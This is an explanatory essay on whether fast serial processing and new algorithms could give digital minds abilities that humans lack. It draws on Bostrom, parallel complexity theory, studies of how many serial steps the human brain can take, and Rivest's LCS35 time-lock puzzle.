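# Whether fast serial processing and new algorithms for digital hardware could yield qualitatively new cognitive abilities

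## The claim, and how it can be tested

A neuron in the human brain fires at most a few hundred times a second. A processor core in an ordinary computer performs billions of operations in that time, and each can use the result of the one before. The brain makes up for its slower parts by having very many of its neurons, which number somewhat fewer than 100 billion, work at once. Several writers on the future of artificial intelligence have argued that, because of this difference, algorithms designed for fast digital hardware might give machines not only more speed but also cognitive abilities that no human brain has.

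The argument belongs to a wider debate about superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. If a superintelligent machine only had human thoughts more quickly, people could reach any one of those thoughts by taking longer over it. Extra time would not help them with thoughts that a brain cannot carry out.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version of this claim is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as part of a list of ten advantages open to digital minds. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the full list. Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 firings a second and that of a microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. The brain therefore has to rely on parallel processing, and anything it does in under a second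 can use no more than about a hundred sequential operations. Many of the most useful algorithms in computing are hard to run in parallel. Bostrom concludes that many cognitive tasks would be done far more efficiently if the brain's skill at matching patterns were integrated with fast sequential processing. A later entry in the list adds that programmers may develop new algorithms to exploit "the distinct affordances of digital hardware", such as fast serial processing. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had already listed the same advantage in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), under the name "increased serial depth".

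Bostrom's two remarks differ in strength. Greater efficiency saves time or effort, but it may not widen the range of possible thoughts. The remark about new algorithms comes in a passage about new faculties, where his example is eyesight. People reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from the flat images on their retinas without feeling any effort, although this takes a massive amount of computation, yet they struggle with textbook geometry. Bostrom attributes the difference to the brain having dedicated machinery for vision and none for geometry. A mind with equally specialised machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy would have a big advantage over people, who must rely on general-purpose reasoning for those subjects.

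Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes what such a faculty might be like. The example, which Kaj Sotala takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex", a part of a mind that perceives computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. Eyesight works by picking out what stays constant: a blue cup looks blue in yellow light and in red light, although the wavelengths that reach the eye differ. A codic cortex would do the same for programs. The Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, has a short program that calls itself repeatedly and another that runs through a loop. The two look quite different on the page. A mind with a codic cortex would see them at a glance as the same piece of code. (No such faculty could succeed with every pair of programs, since no algorithm can decide in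 all cases whether two programs do the same thing. But eyesight makes mistakes too.)

Sotala offers this as speculation, and makes more modest claims about serial speed under a separate heading. A mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for every one of ours, and even a 10% advantage would give it more than an extra month of thinking each year. Both examples describe human thought at a higher rate. In Sotala's survey, the new kind of ability comes from the new module, which need not depend on fast serial processing at all. A codic cortex might combine the two, because often the only way to see how a program behaves is to run it, one instruction after another. Evidence for the claim has to come from particular cases, but neither Bostrom's list nor Sotala's discussion of modules names an actual algorithm that needs fast serial hardware and gives a mind a new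 faculty.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his terms for the two outcomes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, as people can carry out tasks that other animals cannot. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom allows that either kind could eventually build the other, so their "indirect reach" is the same even though they are initially good at different tasks. The more direct claim about serial processing is that speed itself, with the right algorithms, is a source of quality.

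### Serial steps and parallel work

Suppose someone has to add up 1,024 receipts. One person with a calculator makes 1,023 additions, one after another. If 512 people share the job, each adds a pair of receipts, then half of them add the resulting sums in pairs, then a quarter, and so on until a single total remains after ten rounds. The total work, meaning the number of operations, is still 1,023 additions. But the serial depth, meaning the length of the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the one before, falls from 1,023 to 10. This is parallel computation, in which many operations happen at the same time because none of them needs another's result.

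Some tasks that look serial can be done in parallel. One example is a treasure hunt through 1,024 numbered boxes, in which each box contains the number of the next one and the last contains the prize. A lone hunter has to open them in order. With a helper at every box, all the boxes can be opened at once. Each helper then asks the helper at the next box where that box leads, and so learns what lies two places ahead. In the next round, each asks the helper two places ahead what they have learned, and so learns what lies four places ahead. The distance doubles with each round, so ten rounds after the boxes are opened, the helper at the start of the trail knows where it ends. This takes about 11,000 small actions instead of 1,024, but reduces the depth from 1,024 steps to 11. The method fails if each clue makes sense only to someone who has the answer to the previous one, because helpers further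 along would have to prepare for every answer that might arrive, and there may be far too many.

Most real tasks mix the two kinds of work, and Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the consequence. Let f be the fraction of a job that can run in parallel and n the number of processors. If one processor needs one unit of time for the whole job, then n processors need (1 − f) for the serial part, which they cannot share, and f/n for the rest. So

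speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

For a job that is 95% parallel, f = 0.95, and a thousand processors give a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or just under 20. Suppose the job takes one processor 100 hours, of which 5 are serial work and 95 are parallel. A thousand processors finish the parallel work in less than six minutes, but the serial work still takes 5 hours. A million processors would do hardly any better, because the speedup can never pass 20. A single processor that ran a thousand times faster would finish the whole job in six minutes, because it would speed up the serial work too.

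A well-known reply, which Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that in practice people who get more processors tend to take on larger problems, and it is mostly the parallel part that grows. If the same thousand processors do 5 hours of serial work and then 5 hours of parallel work, they complete in ten hours what would have taken one processor 5,005 hours. That is about 500 times as fast, but the gain comes from doing a much larger job rather than finishing the original one much sooner. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power might give a mind something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought at once and more considerations in view for each decision. This complicates any test of the claim, because a machine could gain a new ability from more parallel processing, with no increase in serial speed.

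### Problems that seem to resist parallel work

Computer scientists have a theory of which problems can be solved faster with extra processors. It begins with the class P, the set of problems that some algorithm can solve in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the input. These are roughly the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time.

The class NC is the part of P that contains problems that parallelise well. The number of processors may grow as a power of n, but the running time may grow only as a power of the logarithm of n. For a million items, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so a running time of the logarithm squared is only about 400 rounds. Adding two long numbers is in NC. The method children learn at school is serial, because each column waits for the carry from the column to its right, but another method works out all the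 carries in a few rounds.

P-complete problems are the problems in P that seem least likely to belong to NC. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into a case of it, and the translation is easy to do in parallel. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P, and P would equal NC. Most researchers think the two classes are different. If so, P-complete problems are inherently serial. A computer can solve them in a reasonable number of steps, but adding processors cannot shorten the chain of steps enough to put them in NC. Adding processors could still save many steps. For example, a method that reduced the depth from n to the square root of n would turn a million steps into a thousand, but it would not put the problem in NC.

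*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to machine learning and uses Rule 110 to show that simple rules can produce such a problem. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is either on or off, and eight rules determine its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a given cell's state many steps later is P-complete. As far as anyone knows, no general method is much better than working out the steps in order.

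Liu and colleagues also use Sudoku as an analogy. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take the same total work as a single hard puzzle, but only the stack goes faster with more processors. The analogy helps intuition but is mathematically loose, because Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems as fast as those for problems in P. Liu and colleagues note that for problems beyond P, the obstacle is the amount of computation, and the order of the steps matters less.

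They state two further limits on how far the theory applies to thinking. Inherent seriality describes a problem's worst case, so a parallel method may still handle most instances in practice. A parallel method may also give an approximate answer that is good enough. Brains presumably rely on both. For example, a person can catch a ball without calculating its path exactly.

Nobody has proved that P and NC differ. A proof would have to rule out every possible fast parallel algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the same point about the more famous question of whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. He is confident that the two differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. Eight days earlier, in *HOLY SHIT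 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Scott Aaronson had written that he felt a proof was not far off, because AI systems had just proved several limits on algorithms that had seemed nearly as hard to prove. Both opinions are about P and NP, and a proof that those differ would not settle whether P and NC do.

Recent results give some reason for caution about such beliefs. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported. The hypothesis, which dated from 1999, held that any algorithm for a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes time that grows as 2 to the power of some constant multiple of n. Researchers had derived many other results about hard problems from it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes lowering his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% on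 this news, then raising it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture in November. These changes are small, and the belief that P differs from NC has its own evidence, chiefly that decades of searching have produced no fast parallel method for any P-complete problem. But that belief is still unproven, so these problems are "inherently serial" only as far as anyone knows.

### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

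The other half of the claim is the phrase "qualitatively new", and people use it for at least three different things.

In the most demanding sense, an ability is new only if a person could not exercise it even in principle, given unlimited time and paper. Serial speed is unlikely to produce such an ability, because a person with a pencil could follow any program's instructions one at a time.

An ability might instead be new in practice, because a person could not exercise it within a lifetime. Someone carrying out one simple step every second, eight hours a day for fifty years, would complete about half a billion steps. A processor that runs at 2 billion steps a second needs about a quarter of a second for the same number, and in one hour it completes as many as more than 13,000 people would in their working lives. A large enough crowd could finish that hour's work in an afternoon if the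 steps were independent. Fast serial processing makes the clearest difference when each step depends on the one before, because people could then only take over from one another, and the work would last hundreds of thousands of years however many of them there were.

An ability might also be new in the sense that people cannot understand it, even when the machine shows its result and its reasons. Bostrom comes close to this idea when he discusses memory in AI Impacts' excerpt. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information, and a mind with much more room might directly grasp relationships that people can handle only by "plodding calculation". But this ability would come from memory capacity rather than speed, so a slow machine with a large memory could have it too. People can also easily mistake what they have not yet understood for what they cannot understand. Aaronson thinks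 it may take years to understand the AI proofs of 2026, which implies that people will eventually understand them.

Much of the dispute depends on which meaning is chosen. If practical impossibility is enough, then a sufficiently fast machine has new abilities almost by definition, and Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality begins to blur, since quality superintelligence is the power to do what people *in practice* cannot. If only a limit on understanding counts, speed may be irrelevant. Bostrom's comparison with animals suggests that he has something like the second meaning in mind, since no one supposes that a chimpanzee would master algebra if it had ten thousand years.

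### Five questions to ask of a case

*Does the task need more serial steps than a person could take?* This depends on the task's depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. A person could take roughly half a billion steps at most in a working life. A task can involve many operations and still have little depth. Adding up the incomes of 330 million people takes nearly 330 million additions, but the pairing method used for the receipts does it in 29 rounds.

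A deep computation may still be only one of several ways to reach the answer, so one has to ask whether parallel work or an insight could replace the steps. One example is the problem of pairing off n men and n women so that everyone has a willing partner. For twenty couples, trying every arrangement means checking about 2.4 quintillion, while a method from the early days of algorithm design needs some thousands of steps. In the 1980s researchers found ways to solve the problem in parallel in very few rounds, provided that the processors could make random choices. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a new paper by five mathematicians and computer scientists that removes the need for randomness. The problem stayed the same while the serial depth it seemed to require kept falling, so its apparent need for fast processors reflected the algorithms known at the time.

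It is hard to tell whether a gain came from serial speed or from scale, memory or training, because computers have improved in all these ways together. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. These figures don't show how much of the hardware gain came from serial speed. According to Liu and colleagues, machine-learning researchers have the same difficulty because they usually report computation as a single total that treats width and depth as interchangeable. The cleanest experiment would hold total work, memory and training fixed and change only the number of sequential steps.

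*Can people follow and use the result?* Using it may be far easier than producing it. Someone who receives a list of couples can check it by asking each person, without knowing how the algorithm found the pairs. Following the result is harder and comes in degrees, from checking each step, to seeing why the whole works, to being able to do something similar next time. If people can learn an ability once a machine has shown them how, it was beyond them only in practice. An ability that stays opaque after long study by capable people is better evidence for a difference in kind, although a clearer explanation could still turn up.

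The last question is whether the fast processing serves general thinking or one narrow task. Pocket calculators have outpaced people at arithmetic for decades, and hardly anyone regards them as a new sort of mind. Bostrom proposes combining pattern matching and fast sequential processing in one system, with each feeding the other. A person at a computer already has both, but the exchange between them is slow, since the person has to type a request, wait, and read the answer at a few words a second. A mind that could run a million exact steps in the middle of a thought, and use the result to steer the rest of that thought, would be closer to what Bostrom describes. Whether this would give it new abilities, or only save the time a person spends typing and reading, depends on how often ordinary thinking has a use for that many exact steps.

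## How many steps a human brain can take in a row

People can name a picture, or tell whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs several milliseconds to take in signals from other neurons and fire. If each operation takes 5 milliseconds and has to wait for the one before, only 100 fit in half a second. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made a similar argument in 1982, in the paper that gave the name "connectionism" to research on brain-like networks. The limit became known as the 100-step rule, and it is the source of Bostrom's figure of about a hundred sequential operations.

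Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) pointed out in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* that AI programs of the 1980s took millions of steps over the same tasks and did them less well. The brain makes up for taking fewer steps by having more connections. One neuron can link to thousands of others, while a component on a chip of that time rarely linked to more than six. But the number of neurons the brain can use in parallel is also limited. The retina has more than a million output cells, so a visual system with a separate neuron for every line between two of them would need about 500 billion neurons, several times as many as the whole brain has. Feldman and colleagues also calculated that a neuron can pass on only a few bits in the time available. That is too little to convey anything as complicated as a description of a face, so most of what the brain knows about faces must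 lie in the pattern of connections.

The rule is approximate because neurons have no common clock, and a single neuron may combine its inputs in several stages before it fires. The true number of steps could easily be a few times larger or smaller than 100, but this hardly matters when comparing the brain with a processor that is millions of times faster.

Part of the half second goes on moving the mouth or hand, so the brain must recognise the picture in less time than that. To find out how much less, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed volunteers photographs they had never seen before for 20 milliseconds each. The volunteers had to respond only if a photograph contained an animal, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. They were right 94% of the time and typically took 445 milliseconds to respond. But the recordings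 for photographs with and without animals had already begun to differ after about 150 milliseconds, which is time for about 30 steps of 5 milliseconds.

A difference in brain signals doesn't prove that the decision is complete. But the fastest responses in such experiments, including the movement, come about 250 milliseconds after the picture appears, which would allow at most 50 steps. Practice does not seem to reduce the time. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on one set of photographs for three weeks and found that they sorted new photographs as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers concluded that the visual system works through stages that cannot be compressed.

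These results show how much a computation can do in only a few serial steps. Spotting an animal in an unfamiliar scene was far beyond the computers of 1996, despite their advantage in serial speed. If taking more serial steps gives a mind new abilities, they are probably in other kinds of tasks.

### One decision at a time

The 100-step rule applies only to what people do in under a second. In a minute of thought, neurons could fire in a sequence of 12,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. Conscious reasoning seems to advance much more slowly, in larger steps.

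Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people make two quick decisions close together. For example, a volunteer might press one of two keys according to the pitch of a tone, then say a word according to the colour of a light. The volunteer answers both promptly if the light comes a second after the tone, but is late in answering the light if it comes only a tenth of a second after. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that people can perceive the light while still dealing with the tone, but can't choose a response to it until they have chosen one for the tone. If each choice takes 300 milliseconds and the light comes 100 milliseconds after the tone, the second choice has to wait 200 milliseconds. Practice can shrink the delay considerably for some simple pairs of tasks, so the limit may be less strict for some tasks than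 for others.

Thinking without moving seems to have the same restriction. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give the example of chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one at a time, although following them all at once would be a powerful advantage. They doubt that the brain has too few neurons to do this. A simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. They suggest that the restriction may be inherited from early animals, whose brains had to steer one body towards one piece of food. But they have no convincing account of what in the brain enforces it, and Meister told Scientific American that people's inability to have a thousand thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery".

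Deliberate human thought is slow at each step and follows only one line at a time, which makes the claim about serial speed harder to test. A machine that beats people at planning might do so by examining many plans at once, even if none of its steps is faster than a neuron's.

Memory also limits the length of a chain. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. Bostrom puts the figure at four or five chunks. Someone multiplying two three-digit numbers mentally has to remember the numbers, the partial results and their place in the procedure. Working on paper removes most of that burden, but people still make mistakes. A person who gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about 1 chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000. Checking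 the work helps, but it adds steps.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also tried to measure the overall pace of human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They ask how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task, such as which keys a typist hits but not how hard. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

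The typist's mind might be faster than their fingers. To test this, Zheng and Meister use a contest in which people study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, and 65 / 5.5 is about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is only about 5 bits a second.

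Zheng and Meister's own table gives higher rates for other activities, with 39 bits a second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Some of these figures ignore part of the redundancy in language, and Zheng and Meister treat 10 as an order of magnitude. They are interested in the contrast with the eye's light-sensitive cone cells, which can transmit over a billion bits a second. That is a factor of about 100 million, so even a fivefold error would hardly affect the contrast.

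Some of the replies dispute what the figure covers. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski accept such a limit for deliberate thought but object that it leaves out unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times (2024) that the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Earlier estimates of conscious processing include a maximum of about 40 bits a second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated only 3 to 4 bits a second for the mental control that decides what gets attention.

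In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang suggests how human behaviour can look so complicated when its measured rate is only 10 bits a second. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may make only a few high-level choices a second, such as which face to turn next, while trained movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest. Jiang thinks the 10 bits measure how fast people update those high-level choices, but notes that the measurements all come from outward behaviour and so don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans.

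We can infer little from the figure of 10 bits a second alone about how many steps a brain can take in a row, because the number of bits doesn't determine the number of steps. A single choice among 1,024 options carries 10 bits, and so do ten yes-or-no choices. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, however many steps it took to calculate. The delays between decisions are more direct evidence, and they suggest that a brain can take at most a few deliberate steps a second.

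### Shortcuts that come with practice

Expert calculators seem to go much faster than that. In flash anzan, a Japanese contest, numbers appear briefly on a screen and contestants add them up on an imagined abacus. In 2012 Takeo Sasano correctly added fifteen three-digit numbers that appeared within 1.7 seconds. On paper, this takes 14 additions of three columns each, or 42 column sums before any carrying. Doing them in 1.7 seconds would require about 25 a second. But the total contains only about 12 bits of information, so Sasano's output was about 7 bits a second, which is ordinary by Zheng and Meister's measure.

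Probably no one takes 25 deliberate steps a second. An experienced abacus user has learned the bead movements for each digit as a single pattern, and may update several columns of the imagined abacus together. Other mental calculators rely on facts about numbers. Multiplying 48 by 52 on paper takes four small products and then addition, but a practised calculator sees that the numbers are 2 below and 2 above 50, so the answer is 50² − 2², or 2,496. In 1980 the Indian calculator Shakuntala Devi reportedly multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. The school method needs 169 single-digit products, about six a second, before any adding, so if the report is right she probably used a shorter method.

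Psychologists call it chunking when people learn to treat a group of items as one. Memory champions, for example, often turn two or three playing cards into a single picture and place the pictures along an imagined walk. Practice similarly shortens procedures. A child who doesn't yet know 7 × 8 can add eight sevens, which takes seven additions, but after learning the multiplication table, the child recalls 56 in one step.

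In both cases people use memory to save steps, and the brain has plenty of memory. Zheng and Meister estimate that its connections could store at most about 50 terabytes. They calculate that a person who took in information at a card champion's pace, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

But for some problems the memory needed grows much too quickly. One example is Rule 110, the row of on-and-off cells from the discussion of P-complete problems. A cell's next state depends on three cells, so a table of eight entries is enough to look one step ahead. Its state two steps ahead depends on five cells, so the table needs 32 entries. To jump ten steps at once, a person would have to memorise the outcome for every pattern of 21 cells, which is about 2 million entries. Jumping twenty steps would take about 2 trillion. Chunking can still help with patterns that come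 up often, which is presumably why it works so well in arithmetic and chess, but it cannot shorten every long chain of steps.

### A lifetime of steps

The earlier estimate of half a billion steps covered only a working life. A more generous budget would be one deliberate step every second, 16 hours a day, for 70 years:

3,600 × 16 × 365 × 70 ≈ 1.5 billion steps

A waking lifetime lasts about 1.5 billion seconds. If a person takes one step a second, a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second completes as many cycles in about three-quarters of a second. If the person takes three steps a second, the processor needs a little over two seconds. Even if one counts neural steps of 5 milliseconds each, a waking lifetime contains only about 300 billion, which the processor matches in two and a half minutes.

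However, a thought involves far more computation than a processor cycle. In one cycle a processor core might add two numbers, whereas in one second a person might use billions of neurons to recognise an old friend and remember owing them money. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by Bostrom that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. At one operation per cycle, a single 2-gigahertz core would take about a year and a half to perform that many. Large language models also need many processor cycles for each step. They write at most some hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, on chips that run at more than a billion cycles a second.

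The lifetime budget is a fair comparison only when each step is simple enough for a processor to do in a cycle or so, such as adding two digits or applying one of the eight rules of Rule 110. Even then, the processor may have to wait about 100 nanoseconds, or 200 cycles, to fetch a number from main memory. If every step needs such a fetch, 1.5 billion steps take two and a half minutes. The machine's advantage on such tasks is still enormous. But most of what people call thinking consists of large steps, and we can't infer from a processor's cycle rate how quickly it could do those.

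### What evolution could have found

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested that natural selection may have missed some efficient algorithms because it could only build minds out of slow parts. He imagines an image-processing method that needs far fewer total operations than the brain's but has to do 1,000 of them in sequence. At 5 milliseconds per step, an animal would need five seconds to see what was in front of it, so evolution would never have arrived at that method, however little energy it used.

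Byrnes considers two reasons to think that no such method exists. The first is that AI researchers might have found it by now, although they took the idea of neural networks from the brain and may never have looked very hard elsewhere. The second is that long chains of steps may not be much use for processing images. He finds this plausible, and Thorpe and colleagues' result fits it well. He is less sure that this holds for reasoning and planning, where he can imagine a kind of thought that is mostly like ours but sometimes uses a fast serial calculation. He points out that people find laptops very useful, and that the same kind of computation might also be useful in the low-level machinery of a mind.

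He was replying to Jacob Cannell, who had written a long essay on the efficiency of the brain. Cannell accepts that a parallel version of an algorithm sometimes needs somewhat more operations than a serial one, but he thinks the energy used to move data along wires matters more than the number of operations. A conventional processor has to fetch most of its data from a distance, while the brain stores its memories in the same connections that do the computing, so the data hardly has to travel. Cannell also argues that adding transistors does not increase serial speed much. A chip built for serial work may have tens of billions of transistors but only a few dozen cores, while a graphics chip uses a similar number of transistors for tens of thousands of arithmetic units. The serial chip's clock rates are not much higher than the graphics chip's.

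Byrnes answered with the example of computing a sine. A program with only two cycles has to look the answer up in a huge table. With ten cycles, it can first reduce the angle to a standard range and use a smaller table. With 200, it can calculate the sine without a table. Like the two-cycle program, a brain that has to answer within a hundred steps may use a lot of memory to avoid calculation, as a child does by memorizing the multiplication table.

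Cannell's argument gives good reason to expect that most of the hardware in an efficient thinking machine will be parallel. But Byrnes also makes a smaller proposal, to attach a small, fast serial processor to a large parallel one, and Cannell's argument is weaker against that. The serial part would not have to grow with the rest, and a single processor core uses few resources. If only a few parts of thinking need long chains of exact steps, a few such cores might be enough. Byrnes doesn't claim to know that any part of thinking needs such chains, and his one detailed example, calculating a sine, is something people have been able to do on paper for centuries.

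## A puzzle that must be solved one step at a time

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th birthday with a time capsule. The cryptographer Ron Rivest designed a puzzle to lock it, called LCS35, which he meant to take 35 years to solve. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides the result by a given 616-digit number and keeps the remainder. The solver then repeats these steps on each new remainder, for a total of 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. The last remainder unlocks a short message.

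### Why more computers do not help

Rivest had invented this kind of puzzle with Shamir and Wagner in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996). They wanted to encrypt a diary or a sealed bid so that nobody could read it until a chosen time. Using a key short enough to guess wouldn't guarantee the delay. If one computer needed ten years to try every possible key, ten thousand computers could divide the keys among themselves and finish in about nine hours. The three wanted a task whose steps had to be done in order, so that adding computers wouldn't make it faster.

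Repeated squaring seems to be such a task, because each squaring needs the remainder from the one before. The trick that shortened the treasure hunt through 1,024 boxes doesn't work here, because it would need a helper for every possible remainder. There are more than 10⁶¹⁵ of those, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The solver also can't skip the divisions and take a single remainder at the end. Without the divisions, the number doubles in length at every squaring, and after 300 squarings it would have more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

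Computers can still do some of the work within a squaring in parallel, by multiplying many pairs of digits at once. Rivest and colleagues allowed for this, but they knew of no way to start one squaring before the previous one had finished.

### The solution of 2019

To make the puzzle last 35 years, Rivest had to forecast the speed of computers. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he explains that he started from 3,000 squarings a second in 1999 and expected computers to become 13 times as fast by 2012, then five times as fast again by 2034. He assumed that the solver would move the calculation to the fastest available chip every year.

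Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019, about fifteen years early, using an ordinary desktop PC. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives Fabrot's computing time as three years and three months. That works out at about 780,000 squarings a second, four times the speed Rivest had forecast for 2034. A team led by the technology executive Simon Peffers finished on 10 May after only two months, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged to suit one task.

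Neither solver found a way round the chain of squarings. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest says that this challenge "remains unbroken", but that a single squaring took far fewer resources than he had predicted. Clock rates don't explain the improvement, since they are still well below the 10 billion cycles a second he expected by 2012. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* describes a later chip design based on the Peffers team's squaring method. The chip ran at only 159 million cycles a second, more than 20 times slower than a desktop PC, yet it squared a 1,024-bit number and found the remainder in four cycles, or 25 nanoseconds. It does many small multiplications at once, stores spare bits so that carries don't travel the whole length of the number, and looks up precomputed remainders in tables instead of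 dividing.

The speed of a serial task therefore depends on how soon each next step can begin, and a machine with a slower clock can finish first if it does more work in parallel within each step. Fabrot's PC had a much faster clock but needed several thousand cycles for each squaring.

Rivest has since set a harder puzzle. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), it requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and uses a 3,072-bit modulus (the number each square is divided by). At the Peffers team's pace, solving it would take about 150 years, not counting the extra time needed to square larger numbers.

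### The same work by hand

Squaring a 616-digit number on paper takes 616 × 616, or about 380,000, products of single digits. At one product a second, a person could do just under 4,000 squarings in a waking lifetime of 1.5 billion seconds, with no time left to add up the products or do the long division. Solving LCS35 would take 20 billion such lifetimes, one after another.

A crowd could share the work within each squaring. Even if 400,000 people completed one squaring every minute, day and night, they would need about 150 million years. They would also have to avoid mistakes, because one wrong digit spoils every remainder that follows. Åberg (2019), in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, quotes Fabrot's report that his arithmetic software completed all the squarings without failing.

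By this route, then, solving LCS35 is an ability that people lack in practice, and hiring more people would not give it to them.

### What a person with the factors can do

Rivest could find the answer to his own puzzle without waiting 35 years, because he had made n by multiplying two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows those primes can skip almost all the squarings.

A small version with n = 77 shows how. Starting from 2, the remainders are

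4, 16, 25, 9, 4, …

The fourth squaring, for example, gives 25² = 625, which is 8 × 77 + 9, so the remainder is 9. After k squarings the solver has the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2ᵏ, so the answer after 1,000 squarings is the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰, an exponent with 302 digits. But 77 = 7 × 11, and by Euler's theorem 2 raised to the power (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. Since multiplying by 1 changes nothing, one can subtract multiples of 60 from the exponent without changing the answer. Dividing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by 60 leaves 16, so the answer is the remainder of 2¹⁶, which is 9 and takes only four squarings to find.

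In this example, a solver who didn't know the factors would soon notice that the remainders repeat every four steps. With large random primes, the cycle is almost certainly far too long for anyone to reach its end.

For an n with prime factors p and q, and t squarings, the general rule is

answer = 2ᵉ mod n, where e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and "mod" means the remainder after division. In LCS35, finding e takes about 46 squarings, and raising 2 to the power e takes about 2,050 more. Fabrot's PC could do all of them in about three milliseconds. A person could even do them on paper, in roughly one waking lifetime including the long divisions. Two numbers of about 308 digits each thus reduce the work from 20 billion lifetimes to one.

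But those two numbers are very hard to find. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit (270-digit) number. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepMind's agents found a more efficient way to factor 1,024-bit numbers, but that 2,048-bit keys, about the size of Rivest's n, remained secure. Because many processors can share the work of factoring, a large enough parallel effort could open a time-lock puzzle without the long chain of squarings, although for numbers of this size the squarings take much less computation.

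### A serial function that was not so serial

Time-lock puzzles led to a wider family of functions. *Theory and applications of verifiable delay functions* (Hoffmann, 2025) defines a verifiable delay function as one that takes a set number of serial steps to compute but whose result anyone can check much faster. One use is in fair lotteries. In the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, 32 participants take turns contributing to a random number that decides who will add later blocks of transactions. The last participant can try several contributions and submit whichever gives the best outcome. If the outcome appeared only after a long serial computation, that participant would have to choose a contribution before knowing the outcome.

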